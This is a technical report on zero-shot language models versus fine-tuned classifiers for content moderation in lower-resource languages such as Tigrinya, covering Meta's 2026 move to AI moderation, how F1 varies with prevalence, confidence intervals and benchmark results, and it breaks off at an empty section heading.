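# Zero-shot language models and specialised models for content moderation in lower-resource languages

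## The tasks, languages and models being compared

Content moderation means deciding which posts on an online platform break its rules, and whether to remove them, hide them or leave them up. Large platforms receive far more posts than people can read, so software makes most of the first decisions. Developers can train that software on years of labelled examples in English, but a platform whose users write in Tigrinya, Bengali or Roman Urdu (Urdu typed in Latin letters) often has few or no examples in those languages. One option is a general-purpose model, meaning a large language model such as GPT, Llama or Gemma that developers built for many tasks and languages. The platform gives it a written rule and a post, and asks whether the post breaks the rule. The other option is a specialised model, which somebody has trained further for the task, the region's languages or the culture.

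### Meta's move to language models

In March 2026, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, announced that over the next few years it would deploy "more advanced AI systems" to enforce its rules and rely less on outside vendors, the contract firms that supply many of its human reviewers (Meta, 2026). Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) describes the new tools as built on large language models. People would still make the riskiest decisions, such as those on appeals against disabled accounts and reports to the police. Meta said the new systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, while the older ones covered about 80 languages.

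That 98% is a share of people online, not of languages. With roughly six billion people online, the remaining 2% would be about 120 million, who could include the speakers of thousands of small languages. The two measures are easy to confuse. Within days, the co-chairs of the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, gave the figure as 98% of the languages that people online speak (Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*). A system may also perform poorly in a language it covers.

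The change then happened faster than "the next few years" suggests. According to heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), which summarises a Financial Times report from June, language models had by then taken over half of all requests for human review, and Meta expected them to handle nine in ten tasks for some types of content by the end of the year. In *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, Harrison Dupré (2026) relays complaints from Meta employees, published by the Guardian in November, that the systems have trouble with nuance, particularly in languages other than English, and take down posts that should stay up. Some of the remaining teams have only half or two-thirds of their former staff, and users find it harder to get a wrong decision reversed.

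Meta replied that in its latest tests the systems made on average 13% fewer mistakes than humans and found 10% more violations. The same two figures appear in the June reporting, so the "latest tests" may not have been very recent. The staff and the company could both be right, because an average over all languages can hide a bad result in some of them. In an invented example, human reviewers get 10% of decisions wrong in every language. The AI system gets 8% wrong in the large languages, which supply 90% of the decisions, and 15% wrong in the small ones, which supply the rest. Its overall error rate is 0.9 × 8% + 0.1 × 15% = 8.7%, so it makes 13% fewer mistakes than the humans overall but 50% more in the small languages.

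Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts enforcement precision at around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of the first half of 2026. Precision is the share of flagged posts that break the rules, so roughly nine in every hundred enforcement actions on Facebook were wrong. These figures are worldwide averages, so they don't show precision in individual languages. They also leave out recall, the share of harmful posts that the system flags, whereas most research comparisons report F1, which combines precision and recall.

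The test itself is also harder to run in languages with few experienced reviewers. Before Meta deploys a system, it compares the system's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers, according to its *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026). But a consultancy that Meta hired to study the 2018 anti-Muslim riots in Sri Lanka found that Facebook had only two people to review content in Sinhala, too few to provide a good standard of comparison for a language with millions of speakers. The finding is cited in *Meta's AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia*, a post from the Association for Progressive Communications (APC), a network of civil-society groups.

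Meta's earlier moderation was also weak in some languages, which makes it easier for a language model to improve on it. APC describes a 2024 investigation, before the new systems arrived, in which somebody submitted 22 advertisements containing anti-Muslim abuse and calls for violence, in Hindi, Gujarati, Kannada, Bengali and English. Meta approved 14 of them. The Oversight Board's co-chairs listed better moderation in lower-resource languages among the possible gains from the new systems. They also named sarcasm, humour and coded language as known weaknesses, and asked Meta to publish test results for different cultures and conflict zones.

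The Oversight Board began its own research on 1 October 2026. In *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026), it promises guidance for the whole industry, based partly on early, confidential access to Meta's system, and invites the public to submit research on lower-resource languages. For now, outsiders can find results for individual languages only in the academic literature, which mostly covers small open models or commercial models that newer ones have replaced.

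### What the labels mean

Moderation research covers several tasks under overlapping names. An invented post shows how they come apart: "Only idiots want the new bridge."

| Label | What the annotator decides | The bridge post |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | Does the post attack people for a protected characteristic, such as religion, ethnicity, caste, gender or disability? | No. Wanting a bridge is not such a characteristic. |
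| Offensive language | Does it contain insulting or vulgar wording, whoever the target is? | Yes: "idiots". |
| Abuse | Is it hostile towards a person or a group? | Yes if any group counts; no if the guidelines require a particular individual. |
| Spam | Is it unwanted bulk, commercial or deceptive posting? | No, unless an account pastes it under hundreds of unrelated posts. |
| Stance | Is the author for, against or neutral towards a given target? | Against the bridge. |

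Stance detection differs from the other tasks because a stance is not an offence. Platforms and researchers use it to follow arguments about an election or a rumour, or to find accounts that coordinate to promote the same position. "Abuse" is the most loosely defined of these terms. Some datasets limit it to personal insults, while *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how platforms use language models, also uses it to cover harassment, manipulation and fraud. Two scores for "abuse detection" may therefore measure performance on quite different tasks.

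If the post instead read "Typical northerners, wanting a new bridge," without the rude word, a filter for offensive language would let it through. But in a country where "northerner" is a polite term for an ethnic or religious group, a local annotator may well call it hateful, while an annotator from elsewhere would see a complaint about regional spending. The argument for regional and cultural models rests mostly on cases like this one.

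Even annotators with the same background disagree. Kath and colleagues cite a 2022 dataset of mostly implicit toxicity, without slurs or open insults, on which human annotators reached only moderate agreement about harm and intent. Reviewers' training also affects how they label posts. In late 2025 the measured share of nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributes the apparent rise to changes in reviewer training and workflow, which altered how reviewers labelled the samples. The "correct labels" used to score a model are therefore the judgements of particular people under particular instructions.

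### Lower-resource languages

People call a language lower-resource because it has few speakers, little digital text for training language models, or few posts labelled for the task at hand. Icelandic has fewer than half a million speakers but a good supply of well-edited text. Bengali has well over two hundred million speakers but far less text on the web than that number would suggest, and labelled Bengali posts for a task such as stance detection are scarcer still. Here, a lower-resource language is one with little digital text or few labelled examples for the task, whatever its number of speakers. Bengali can therefore qualify for one task and not for another.

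A language can have plenty of text and still lack labels or tools for moderation. Digital Watch's *WS #219 Generative AI Llms in Content Moderation Rights Risks*, a summary of a panel discussion, reports that platforms over-moderated Arabic but missed hate speech in Hebrew, a well-documented language, because they lacked a suitable classifier at the time.

Roman Urdu also has no standard spelling, so writers may type the word for "not" as "nahi", "nahin" or "nhi". A model's training data may include a lot of Urdu in its usual script but few of these spellings, and people who post abuse can invent new ones.

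### Prompting and fine-tuning

In zero-shot prompting, the model receives an instruction and the post to judge, with no labelled examples. The instruction might be the platform's rule on hate speech and a request to answer "hateful" or "not hateful". Few-shot prompting adds a handful of labelled posts to the prompt. Neither method changes the model, so the examples must be included in every request. Prompting appeals to platforms because a moderator can rewrite a rule and apply it within hours.

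Encoder models are an older and smaller design. Google released BERT, the best known, in 2018. An encoder takes in a whole passage at once and turns it into a list of numbers that represents its meaning in context, but it does not write replies. Its developers train it to predict hidden words in ordinary text, which requires no labels. XLM-R, which Facebook's researchers released in 2019, was trained this way on web text in 100 languages. Its larger version has about 550 million weights, the adjustable numbers inside a model, while general-purpose models have billions or more.

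Fine-tuning turns such a model into a classifier. Developers add a small output layer with one score per label, show the model labelled posts, and adjust the weights a little after each batch so that the right label scores higher. Kath and colleagues say this takes thousands of hand-labelled examples, which lower-resource languages tend to lack. One way around the shortage is to fine-tune XLM-R on English posts and run it on Bengali ones. Papers often call this "zero-shot transfer", although the model has been trained on the task. Stance researchers also use "zero-shot" for a trained model applied to a new target. In this report, "zero-shot" refers only to prompting a model that has had no training on the task.

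Developers can fine-tune large language models too, but adjusting billions of weights takes a lot of memory. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, reduces the memory needed. A language model consists largely of big tables of weights. LoRA leaves each chosen table W unchanged and learns a correction to it, the product of two thin tables B and A, so that the model computes with W + BA. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million weights. With a rank of 8, B has 4,096 rows and 8 columns and A has 8 rows and 4,096 columns, which makes 65,536 weights to learn, or 0.4% of the original number. The low rank restricts the form the correction can take, but the restricted form is often enough for a narrow task.

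### Models specialised by task, region or culture

A trained classifier is a model that developers have fine-tuned on labelled posts for one moderation task. It may be an encoder such as XLM-R or a large language model with a LoRA adapter. Given enough examples, it learns how the annotators separated violations from acceptable posts, including any habits the written rule doesn't mention. It also learns their systematic errors. If the policy changes, developers need new labels.

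A regional language model has had extra training on the languages of one region, such as Southeast Asia, but none on moderation. Its developers hope it will recognise slang, dialect and mixed languages that a general-purpose model handles badly. It still needs a prompt or fine-tuning before it can classify a post.

Culture-tuned models take a more indirect approach. Their developers fine-tune a language model on survey answers or dialogues meant to express one culture's values, for example about family, religion or authority, then test whether it has become better at recognising what people of that culture find offensive. In the bridge example, a trained classifier would have to learn from labelled posts that "northerner" can be an insult, and a regional model might have learned it from local text. A culture-tuned model would have to infer it from opinions on unrelated subjects.

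The options overlap because "zero-shot" describes how a platform uses a model, while these specialisations describe how developers made it. A platform can prompt a regional or culture-tuned model zero-shot. Meta's case is also mixed. According to heise, the company first used Google's Gemini and then told employees to switch to its in-house model, Muse Spark. Heise also reports that the language models learned partly from human reviewers' past decisions on appeals. Because that is training on the task, it is unclear whether Meta's 13% measures the performance of a general-purpose model given only a prompt.

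Speed and cost are also reasons for platforms to combine models. Kath and colleagues argue that running a large model on every post is often too slow and expensive, so they would reserve it for doubtful cases that a small, fast classifier cannot settle. The large model can also label training data. In one experiment they describe, Horych and colleagues (2025) had three language models label text for media bias, took the majority vote, and trained classifiers on the resulting 48,330 labels. The classifiers beat the zero-shot performance of those three models by 5–9% on a measure of correlation between predicted and true labels. This method is appealing for lower-resource languages because it replaces the thousands of hand-labelled posts they lack, but majority voting only cancels errors that the models do not share, and three models trained on too little Tigrinya may well make the same ones.

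## How F1 is computed and why it changes with prevalence

Several different calculations are called F1, and each depends on prevalence, the share of posts in the test set that are harmful. A model can therefore score 0.86 on one test set and 0.18 on another even if it flags the same share of harmful posts and the same share of harmless posts in both.

### From four counts to a score

In an invented test set of 1,000 posts, human annotators label 100 as hateful. A classifier flags 125 posts, 80 of which the annotators label as hateful.

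| | Classifier flags the post | Classifier leaves it up |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful (100 posts) | 80 true positives (TP) | 20 false negatives (FN) |
| Not hateful (900 posts) | 45 false positives (FP) | 855 true negatives (TN) |

These counts give the classifier's precision, its recall and its F1, which is the harmonic mean of the two:

- Precision = TP / (TP + FP) = 80 / 125 = 0.64
- Recall = TP / (TP + FN) = 80 / 100 = 0.80
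- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) = 160 / 225 = 0.71

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it stays close to the lower of the two. A classifier with a recall of 1.0 and a precision of 0.1 has an F1 of only 0.18, while the ordinary average of the two scores is 0.55.

The same formula works for the harmless class if "not hateful" is the label to find. Precision is then 855 / 875, recall is 855 / 900 and F1 is 0.96. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the two classes' scores, (0.71 + 0.96) / 2 = 0.84. Weighted F1 weights each class by its share of the posts, 0.1 × 0.71 + 0.9 × 0.96 = 0.94. Some papers also report micro-F1, which pools the counts of all classes. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (Opitz, 2024) proves that micro-F1 equals accuracy, the share of correct decisions, when every post gets exactly one label. The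 same set of decisions can therefore have an F1 of 0.71, 0.84 or 0.94, depending on the version reported.

Computing average precision requires the scores behind the four counts. A trained classifier usually gives each post a score and flags the posts above some threshold. Lowering the threshold raises recall or leaves it unchanged, and usually reduces precision. Plotting precision against recall at every threshold gives the precision-recall curve, and average precision is the area under it. To compute it, researchers sort the posts from the highest score to the lowest and add up (Rₖ − Rₖ₋₁) × Pₖ, where Pₖ and Rₖ are precision and recall among the top k posts. This equals the average of the precision values at the positions of the hateful posts. If the three hateful posts in a set of ten come first, third and sixth, average precision is (1/1 + 2/3 + 3/6) / 3 = 0.72.

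*HATEDAY* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses this measure because it suits data in which hateful posts are rare. The measure still depends on prevalence, because a random ordering gets a score roughly equal to the prevalence. It also requires a ranking, and a prompted model that answers only "hateful" or "not hateful" doesn't produce one. Researchers then have to get a score another way, for example from the probability the model gives to each answer.

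### One classifier at four prevalences

The example classifier catches 80% of hateful posts and wrongly flags 5% of the rest (45 of 900). Neither rate depends on how many posts of each kind the test set contains, whereas precision does, as *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance* (2020) points out. Write R for recall, f for the false-positive rate and p for prevalence. Then:

- Precision = pR / (pR + (1 − p)f)
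- F1 = 2R / (1 + R + f(1 − p)/p)

The fraction (1 − p)/p is the number of harmless posts for each hateful one. It is 1 on a balanced test set, 19 at a prevalence of 5%, and about 142 at 0.7%, the average that Tonneau and colleagues measured on Twitter. The F1 formula multiplies this fraction by f, which adds 0.05, 0.95 and 7.1 to the denominator in these three cases.

| Prevalence | Precision | F1, hateful class | Macro-F1 | Weighted F1 |
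|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| 10% | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.94 |
| 5% | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.95 |
| 0.7% | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.58 | 0.97 |

Among 100,000 posts at 0.7% prevalence, the classifier finds 560 of the 700 hateful ones and also flags 4,965 harmless ones, so nine in ten of its flags are wrong. Most of a much better classifier's flags will also be wrong if the target is rare enough. *Selecting a classification performance measure* (Hand, Christen and Ziyad, 2024) gives the example of a fraud detector that correctly classifies 99% of fraudulent transactions and 99% of legitimate ones. If one transaction in a thousand is fraudulent, 91% of its alarms are false.

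Macro-F1 falls more slowly because half of it comes from the harmless class. Researchers often choose it to "treat all classes equally", but each class's F1 still depends on prevalence, as both Opitz and *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) point out. Weighted F1 even rises as hateful posts become rarer, because the score on harmless posts gradually makes up almost all of it.

Prevalence can also change which classifier has the higher F1. Suppose a more cautious classifier catches only 60% of hateful posts but wrongly flags just 1% of the rest. On a balanced set, its F1 is 0.75, against 0.86 for the other classifier. The two are about level at 10% prevalence, and at 0.7% the cautious classifier scores higher, by 0.40 to 0.18. A platform with 0.7% prevalence that chose between them on a balanced benchmark would pick the one with the lower F1 on its own posts.

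Readers can redo the calculation for their own platform if a paper reports recall and the false-positive rate, or enough counts to work them out. *Bad practices in evaluation methodology relevant to class-imbalanced problems* (2018) recommends adjusting precision to the real prevalence in this way, and *Steering LLMs?* (2026) does the same for F1, calling the result "calibrated F1". The adjustment assumes that posts in each class are as difficult to classify on the platform as in the benchmark. Opitz calls a similar projection idealised because it doesn't account for changes in the kind of text. If the harmless posts in a benchmark are mostly about football and those on the platform are mostly political quarrels, the false-positive rate will change too.

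### Flagging everything and flagging nothing

An F1 score means little unless compared with what a useless classifier would get on the same data. A classifier that flags every post has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the prevalence, p, so its F1 on the hateful class is 2p / (1 + p). *A Review of the F-Measure* (Christen, Hand and Kirielle, 2023) calculates this as 0.67 on a balanced set and 0.33 when a fifth of the posts are hateful. At a prevalence of 0.7%, it is 0.014. A prompted model with an F1 of 0.60 on a balanced test set therefore does worse than flagging everything. The example classifier's F1 of 0.18 on realistic data is about 13 times the score for flagging everything.

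*Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy, 2014) proves that a classifier that knows nothing about the posts maximises its expected F1 by flagging all of them. If it flags a random share q of the posts, its expected F1 is about 2pq / (p + q), where p is the prevalence, and this increases with q up to q = 1.

A program that flags nothing has an F1 of 0 on the hateful class. On the harmless class its recall is 1, and at 10% prevalence its precision is 0.9, which makes an F1 of 0.95. Its macro-F1 is therefore 0.47 and its weighted F1 is 0.85. If one paper reports a weighted F1 of 0.85 for a Bengali classifier and another reports an F1 of 0.71 on the hateful class for a prompted model, the Bengali classifier has the higher score but may never have caught a hateful post. At 0.7% prevalence, a program that flags nothing has a weighted F1 of 0.99, higher than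 the example classifier's 0.97. A reader can't convert one kind of F1 into another without the underlying counts, or at least the scores for each class.

### Two formulas called macro-F1

Even two papers that report macro-F1 may use different formulas. One formula calculates F1 for each class and averages the results, as above. The other averages precision and recall separately over the classes, then takes the harmonic mean of the two averages. *Metrics for Multi-Class Classification* (2020), an overview of such measures, defines macro-F1 by the second method and doesn't treat it as unusual.

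The choice of formula hardly matters for the example classifier, whose averaged F1 is 0.837 and F1 of averages is 0.840. However, Opitz and Burst (2019), in *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, prove that the F1 of averages is never lower than the averaged F1 and can be as much as 0.5 higher. In one of their examples, adapted here to moderation, a test set has 100 hateful posts and 10,100 harmless ones, and a classifier flags all the hateful posts and 10,000 of the harmless ones. Precision is about 0.01 and recall is 1 on the hateful class, and these values are reversed on the harmless class. Each class therefore has an F1 of 0.02, and so does their average. But precision and recall both average 0.505, which makes the F1 of averages 0.505. The two formulas can also rank classifiers differently. Opitz and Burst recommend averaging the F1 scores, because the F1 of averages can give a heavily biased classifier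 a misleadingly high score.

Readers often cannot tell which formula a paper used. Opitz examined 42 overview papers from recent SemEval shared tasks, public competitions in which teams build systems for the same language problem. Macro-F1 was the most common measure, but only 23.8% of the papers gave a formula for their measure. In 2023 one team trained and validated its system without realising that the organisers computed macro-F1 the other way.

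### Sampling error

A test set is a sample, and a different sample of posts would have given a somewhat different score. For a recall R measured on n hateful posts, the simplest 95% confidence interval is R ± 1.96 × √(R(1 − R)/n). If a model catches 70 of 100 hateful posts, the margin is 1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3 / 100) = 0.09, so the interval runs from 0.61 to 0.79. Adding 900 harmless posts to the test set would not narrow this interval, because recall is calculated only from the hateful posts.

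This textbook formula is called the Wald interval. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026) shows by simulation that it works badly for small samples and for scores near 1. The Wilson interval corrects for this by, in effect, adding about four imaginary posts, half of them caught and half missed. With 100 hateful posts, the Wilson interval is 0.60–0.78, barely different from the Wald interval. With 30 hateful posts and a recall of 0.88, the Wald interval is 0.763–0.996 and the Wilson interval is 0.719–0.955.

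Narrow intervals require many labelled posts. Estimating a recall of about 0.70 to within 5 points takes 320 hateful posts, by Anglin's calculations, and estimating it to within 2.5 points takes about 1,280. At 0.7% prevalence, annotators would have to label about 46,000 random posts to find those 320. For a language with few annotators, this is a strong reason to build a test set with a higher share of hateful posts, although doing so affects precision and F1 as already described.

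F1 is not a simple proportion, so the Wald and Wilson formulas for proportions don't apply to it directly. *Confidence Intervals for the F1 Score* (Lam, Gopal and Qian, 2023) compares four adapted formulas, but many researchers use the bootstrap instead. They draw 1,000 posts at random from the 1,000 in the test set, putting each one back each time, so some posts appear more than once and others not at all. They compute F1 on this sample, repeat the process thousands of times, and take the range that holds the middle 95% of the results. The example classifier's F1 of 0.71 has a margin of about 7 points either way.

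Bootstrap intervals can also miss the true F1 more often than they should. In Anglin's simulations with 10% prevalence and test sets of 30 to 100 posts, intervals meant to contain the true F1 95% of the time rarely reached 90%. Adding one imaginary post to each of the four cells of the table before resampling largely fixed this.

All these calculations assume that the posts are independent, but posts from the same account often are not. A model may correctly classify posts in one person's spelling but miss everything another person writes. Anglin's correction divides the sample size by 1 + ρ(B − 1), where B is the number of posts per author and ρ is the correlation between the model's successes on posts by the same author. If the 100 hateful posts come from ten accounts with ten posts each, and ρ is 0.1, they are equivalent to only about 53 independent posts, and the 9-point margin on recall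 grows to more than 12.

### Comparing two models on the same posts

When two models judge the same posts, the separate confidence intervals for their scores overstate the uncertainty about which model is better. A sample with many difficult posts lowers both scores, so much of the sampling error cancels out when one score is subtracted from the other.

McNemar's test is a paired test that compares two models' accuracy on the same posts. Suppose the example classifier gets 935 of the 1,000 posts right and a prompted model gets 920 right. Their 95% intervals, 92.0–95.0% and 90.3–93.7%, overlap. But the test uses only the 45 posts where exactly one model is right, because the rest don't help show which model is better. The classifier is right on 30 of these and the prompted model on 15. If the two were equally good, each would have an even chance of being the one that is right on each of these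 posts, and a split at least this uneven would occur only about 4% of the time. Comparing F1 instead of accuracy needs a paired bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the posts together with both models' answers and records the difference between the two F1 scores.

In *Comparison of classifiers in challenge scheme*, Nava-Muñoz, Graff Guerrero and Escalante (2023) applied the paired bootstrap to a competition on offensive language in Mexican Spanish, with 2,182 test tweets, 600 of them offensive. The best system had an F1 of 0.715 on the offensive class and the fourth-best had 0.679. Their separate intervals, 0.686–0.744 and 0.648–0.710, overlap, but the interval for the difference runs from 0.009 to 0.064, which excludes zero. Nava-Muñoz and colleagues write that overlapping intervals are enough to conclude that a difference is not significant, but their own paired result contradicts this.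 The runner-up was 1.3 points behind the best system, and the paired interval for that difference includes zero. Even with 600 offensive tweets, a lead of one or two points could easily be due to chance.

Bestgen (2022), in *Please, Don't Forget the Difference and the Confidence Interval*, recommends that researchers report the confidence interval for the difference between two models' scores instead of declaring a winner. The interval is more useful to a platform, since a gain of between 1 and 6 points may or may not be worth the cost of labelling thousands of posts. However, it accounts only for chance variation in which posts were sampled, not for errors in the labels.

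### The case for F1 and the objections

F1 comes from research on search engines, where a system gets no credit for the millions of irrelevant documents it correctly leaves out. In moderation, F1 likewise gives no credit for harmless posts correctly left up. Adding 9,000 recipes and birthday greetings to the example test set, all correctly left up, raises accuracy from 0.935 to 0.994 but leaves F1 on the hateful class at 0.71. F1 does fall at low prevalence, because in that case the classifier wrongly flags 5% of the additional harmless posts, and F1 counts each mistake.

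*What the F-measure doesn't measure* (Powers, 2015) considers F1 unsuitable for most purposes. In its main example, developers of language software raised F1 by making their systems guess. The word "water" is a noun about 90% of the time, so a program that always answers "noun" gets a recall of 1, a precision of 0.9 and an F1 of 0.95 on nouns without looking at the sentence. This objection is strongest when the class being scored is common, as on a balanced hate-speech benchmark. In realistic data, hateful posts are so rare that always answering "hateful" gives a low F1.

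A more practical objection for a platform is that F1 gives both kinds of error the same weight. Christen and colleagues compare two classifiers that both have an F1 of 0.769 on 300 positive and 700 negative cases. The first has a precision of 0.94 and a recall of 0.65. If the positive cases were hateful posts, it would wrongly flag 12 harmless posts and miss 105 hateful ones. The second has a precision of 0.65 and a recall of 0.93, so it would wrongly flag 148 and miss 20. A platform might well prefer the second during a week of ethnic violence, but it might prefer the first for removing posts in an ordinary political argument.

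A weighted version of F1 can express such a preference: Fβ = (1 + β²) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall). With β = 2, which favours recall, the first classifier scores 0.69 and the second 0.86. With β = 0.5, which favours precision, the first scores 0.86 and the second 0.70. Christen and colleagues advise never reporting F1 without precision and recall. They add that F1 is not the probability of any event, which also makes an average of F1 scores over several datasets hard to interpret.

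*Balanced Accuracy* proposes replacing F1 with the average of recall on the two classes when choosing a language model to act as a judge. For the example classifier, this average is (0.80 + 0.95) / 2 = 0.875 at every prevalence, so it compares models more fairly across test sets. A platform still needs to know precision at its own prevalence, because the classifier would also score 0.875 on Twitter, where nine in ten of its flags would be wrong.

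F1 also depends on the threshold. Lipton and colleagues prove that if a classifier's scores are accurate probabilities, the threshold that gives the highest F1 is half of that F1. To maximise F1, a classifier whose best possible F1 is 0.60 should therefore flag every post with at least a 30% chance of being hateful. A classifier whose best is 0.20 should flag every post with at least a 10% chance, but few platforms would remove a post that is 90% likely to be harmless.

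This complicates comparisons between trained classifiers and prompted models. Developers can adjust a classifier's threshold to raise its F1 on a set of labelled posts, but with a model that answers only yes or no, they can only rewrite the prompt. Part of the classifier's lead may therefore come from a better-placed threshold rather than from being better at separating hateful posts from the rest. Christen and colleagues suggest setting the thresholds so that every system flags the same number of posts. Researchers could count the posts the prompted model flags, then flag the same number of the classifier's highest-scoring posts. Whichever system catches more of the hateful posts then has higher precision, recall and F1.

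## Hate and abuse detection: prompted models against trained classifiers

A classifier trained on a few thousand labelled examples usually gets a higher F1 than a general-purpose model given only a prompt and tested on the same posts. The gap ranges from a point or two (a point is 0.01 of F1) to more than 30 points. Sometimes the prompted model scores higher, mostly when the classifier had few harmful posts to learn from or when the test sentences differ from its training posts.

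### Real posts and constructed sentences

*Can Prompting LLMs Unlock Hate Speech Detection across Languages?* (Ghorbanpour, Dementieva and Fraser, 2025) compared prompted models with trained classifiers in eight languages other than English. Most of these languages have plenty of text, but several of the hate-speech datasets contain only a few thousand labelled posts. The prompted models were Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Aya-101 and BloomZ-7B, all small open models released between 2022 and 2024. The classifiers were two fine-tuned encoders, mDeBERTa and XLM-T. XLM-T is a version of XLM-R with extra training on 198 million tweets. Each test set had 1,000 to 2,000 posts, and the encoders trained on the rest of the same dataset.

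Both kinds of model were also evaluated on HateCheck, a functional test made up of short constructed sentences that each check one known difficulty. A sentence might, for example, deny a hateful claim or contain swearing about a delayed train. The table gives macro-F1 for the better of the two encoders and for the best combination of model and zero-shot prompt.

| Language | Real posts: trained | Real posts: prompted | HateCheck: trained | HateCheck: prompted |
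|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.86 |
| Turkish | 0.93 | 0.76 | – | – |
| German | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.83 |
| Hindi | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.25 | 0.66 |
| Italian | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.54 | 0.79 |
| Portuguese | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.83 |
| Arabic | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.25 | 0.70 |
| French | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.85 |

On real posts, the encoders score higher than prompting in five languages, by as much as 18 points in Spanish. The two approaches are level in Portuguese and Arabic, and prompting is 4 points ahead in French. The prompted scores are somewhat inflated, because each is the best result from four models and about a dozen kinds of prompt. A platform with no labelled posts to test prompts on would probably do worse.

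On HateCheck, the prompted models outperform the encoders in every language, by 58 points in French. In Hindi, Arabic and French, the encoders have a macro-F1 of about 0.25. A program that flags nothing would score about 0.23, because roughly 70% of HateCheck sentences are hateful, so these encoders seem to have flagged almost nothing. Their training datasets also had the smallest shares of hateful posts, 11–23% compared with 31–42% for the other HateCheck languages. An encoder that has learned from such data that hate is rare and tied to certain words may well classify unfamiliar sentences as harmless. Part of the prompted models' lead therefore reflects how badly these encoders failed.

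Neither test is enough to show which model a platform should choose. The real test posts come from the same collections as the training posts, so the encoders could benefit from having learned which topics the collectors searched for and how those annotators judged borderline cases. HateCheck removes that advantage, but its tidy sentences don't look much like social media posts.

Ghorbanpour and colleagues also varied the number of training examples. The encoder outperformed prompting once it was trained on 100–200 labelled posts in Spanish, 300–400 in Hindi and 600–700 in German. These numbers are far below the thousands that platforms often expect to need, but they may not hold for a language such as Tigrinya, which makes up much less of the encoders' pretraining data. A platform could also train on labelled posts from another language, an approach that *When Does Hate Transfer?* (2026)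 tests across 14 languages.

A larger trained model does much better on constructed sentences. *SEAHateCheck* (Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues, 2026) adds functional tests for Indonesian, Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese to an earlier set for Malay, Mandarin, Tamil and Singlish, the English-based creole of Singapore. The researchers used LoRA to tune nine open language models on up to 5,000 social-media posts per language. Tuning raised the F1 of one of these models, Google's Gemma, in seven of the eight languages but lowered it by 12 points in Mandarin, perhaps because the test includes disguised spellings that the training posts lacked.

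Ng and colleagues compared the tuned models with OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model, prompted zero-shot. It scored between 0.80 and 0.89, and beat the best tuned model by 5 to 17 points in Indonesian, Malay, Mandarin and Tamil. In the other four languages, the two were within about 3 points of each other, and the tuned model was usually ahead. A strong general-purpose model can therefore match or beat a much smaller tuned one on this kind of test, but the choice of model matters a lot. DeepSeek, also prompted zero-shot, scored only 0.66 in Tagalog, where o3 scored 0.83.

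Untuned models did worst on counter-speech, which repeats a hateful statement to condemn it. For example, "Anyone who says northerners should be driven out is wrong" contains nearly all the words of a threat, so a model that reacts to those words will flag it.

### Tigrinya

The best evidence for Tigrinya, which has about 10 million speakers, mainly in Eritrea and Ethiopia, comes from *A Multi-Task Benchmark for Abusive Language Detection in Low-Resource Settings* (Gaim, Song and colleagues, 2025). Nine native speakers labelled 13,717 YouTube comments, some in the Ge'ez script and some in Latin letters. The test set has 450 abusive and 450 non-abusive comments, and models are scored by macro-F1.

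| Model | Type | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| TiRoBERTa | Encoder pre-trained only on Tigrinya, then fine-tuned | 0.87 |
| XLM-R (base) | Encoder pre-trained on 100 languages, then fine-tuned | 0.81 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | Zero-shot | 0.71 |
| Gemma-3 4B | Zero-shot | 0.61 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 (February 2025) | Zero-shot | 0.59 |
| Llama-3.2 3B | Zero-shot | 0.37 |

With only 125 million weights, TiRoBERTa scored 15.6 points higher than GPT-4o. Pre-training only on Tigrinya explains just part of this lead, because XLM-R, an encoder with no special focus on African languages, also beat GPT-4o, by 10 points. The 12,317 labelled training comments probably contributed more than the pre-training.

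The prompted models also scored lower because they lacked context. When Gaim and colleagues added the video's title and a description of what it showed, GPT-4o's score rose to 0.75 and Claude Sonnet 3.7's to 0.72. A comment such as "what a clever man" can be praise under one video and an insult under another. A trained classifier also gets only the comment, but it has learned which phrases tend to be abusive on these channels. Adding the video titles didn't improve TiRoBERTa's score on abuse.

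Llama-3.2 3B labelled 96.9% of the comments as abusive. Together with its accuracy of 50.8%, this implies that it flagged about 440 of the 450 abusive comments and 432 of the 450 harmless ones. Its recall was therefore close to 98%, but it hardly distinguished abusive comments from harmless ones. Flagging every comment would give a macro-F1 of 0.33, only slightly below Llama's 0.37.

A prompted model can give the same answer to different comments because it chooses by assigning probabilities to the possible next words, and these depend on the instruction as well as the comment. Gaim and colleagues attribute the model's poor results to its limited understanding of Tigrinya. If the model can barely interpret the comment, its answer depends largely on the instruction, which is the same every time. Fine-tuning would correct this bias, but it remains uncorrected in zero-shot use.

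### Other African languages

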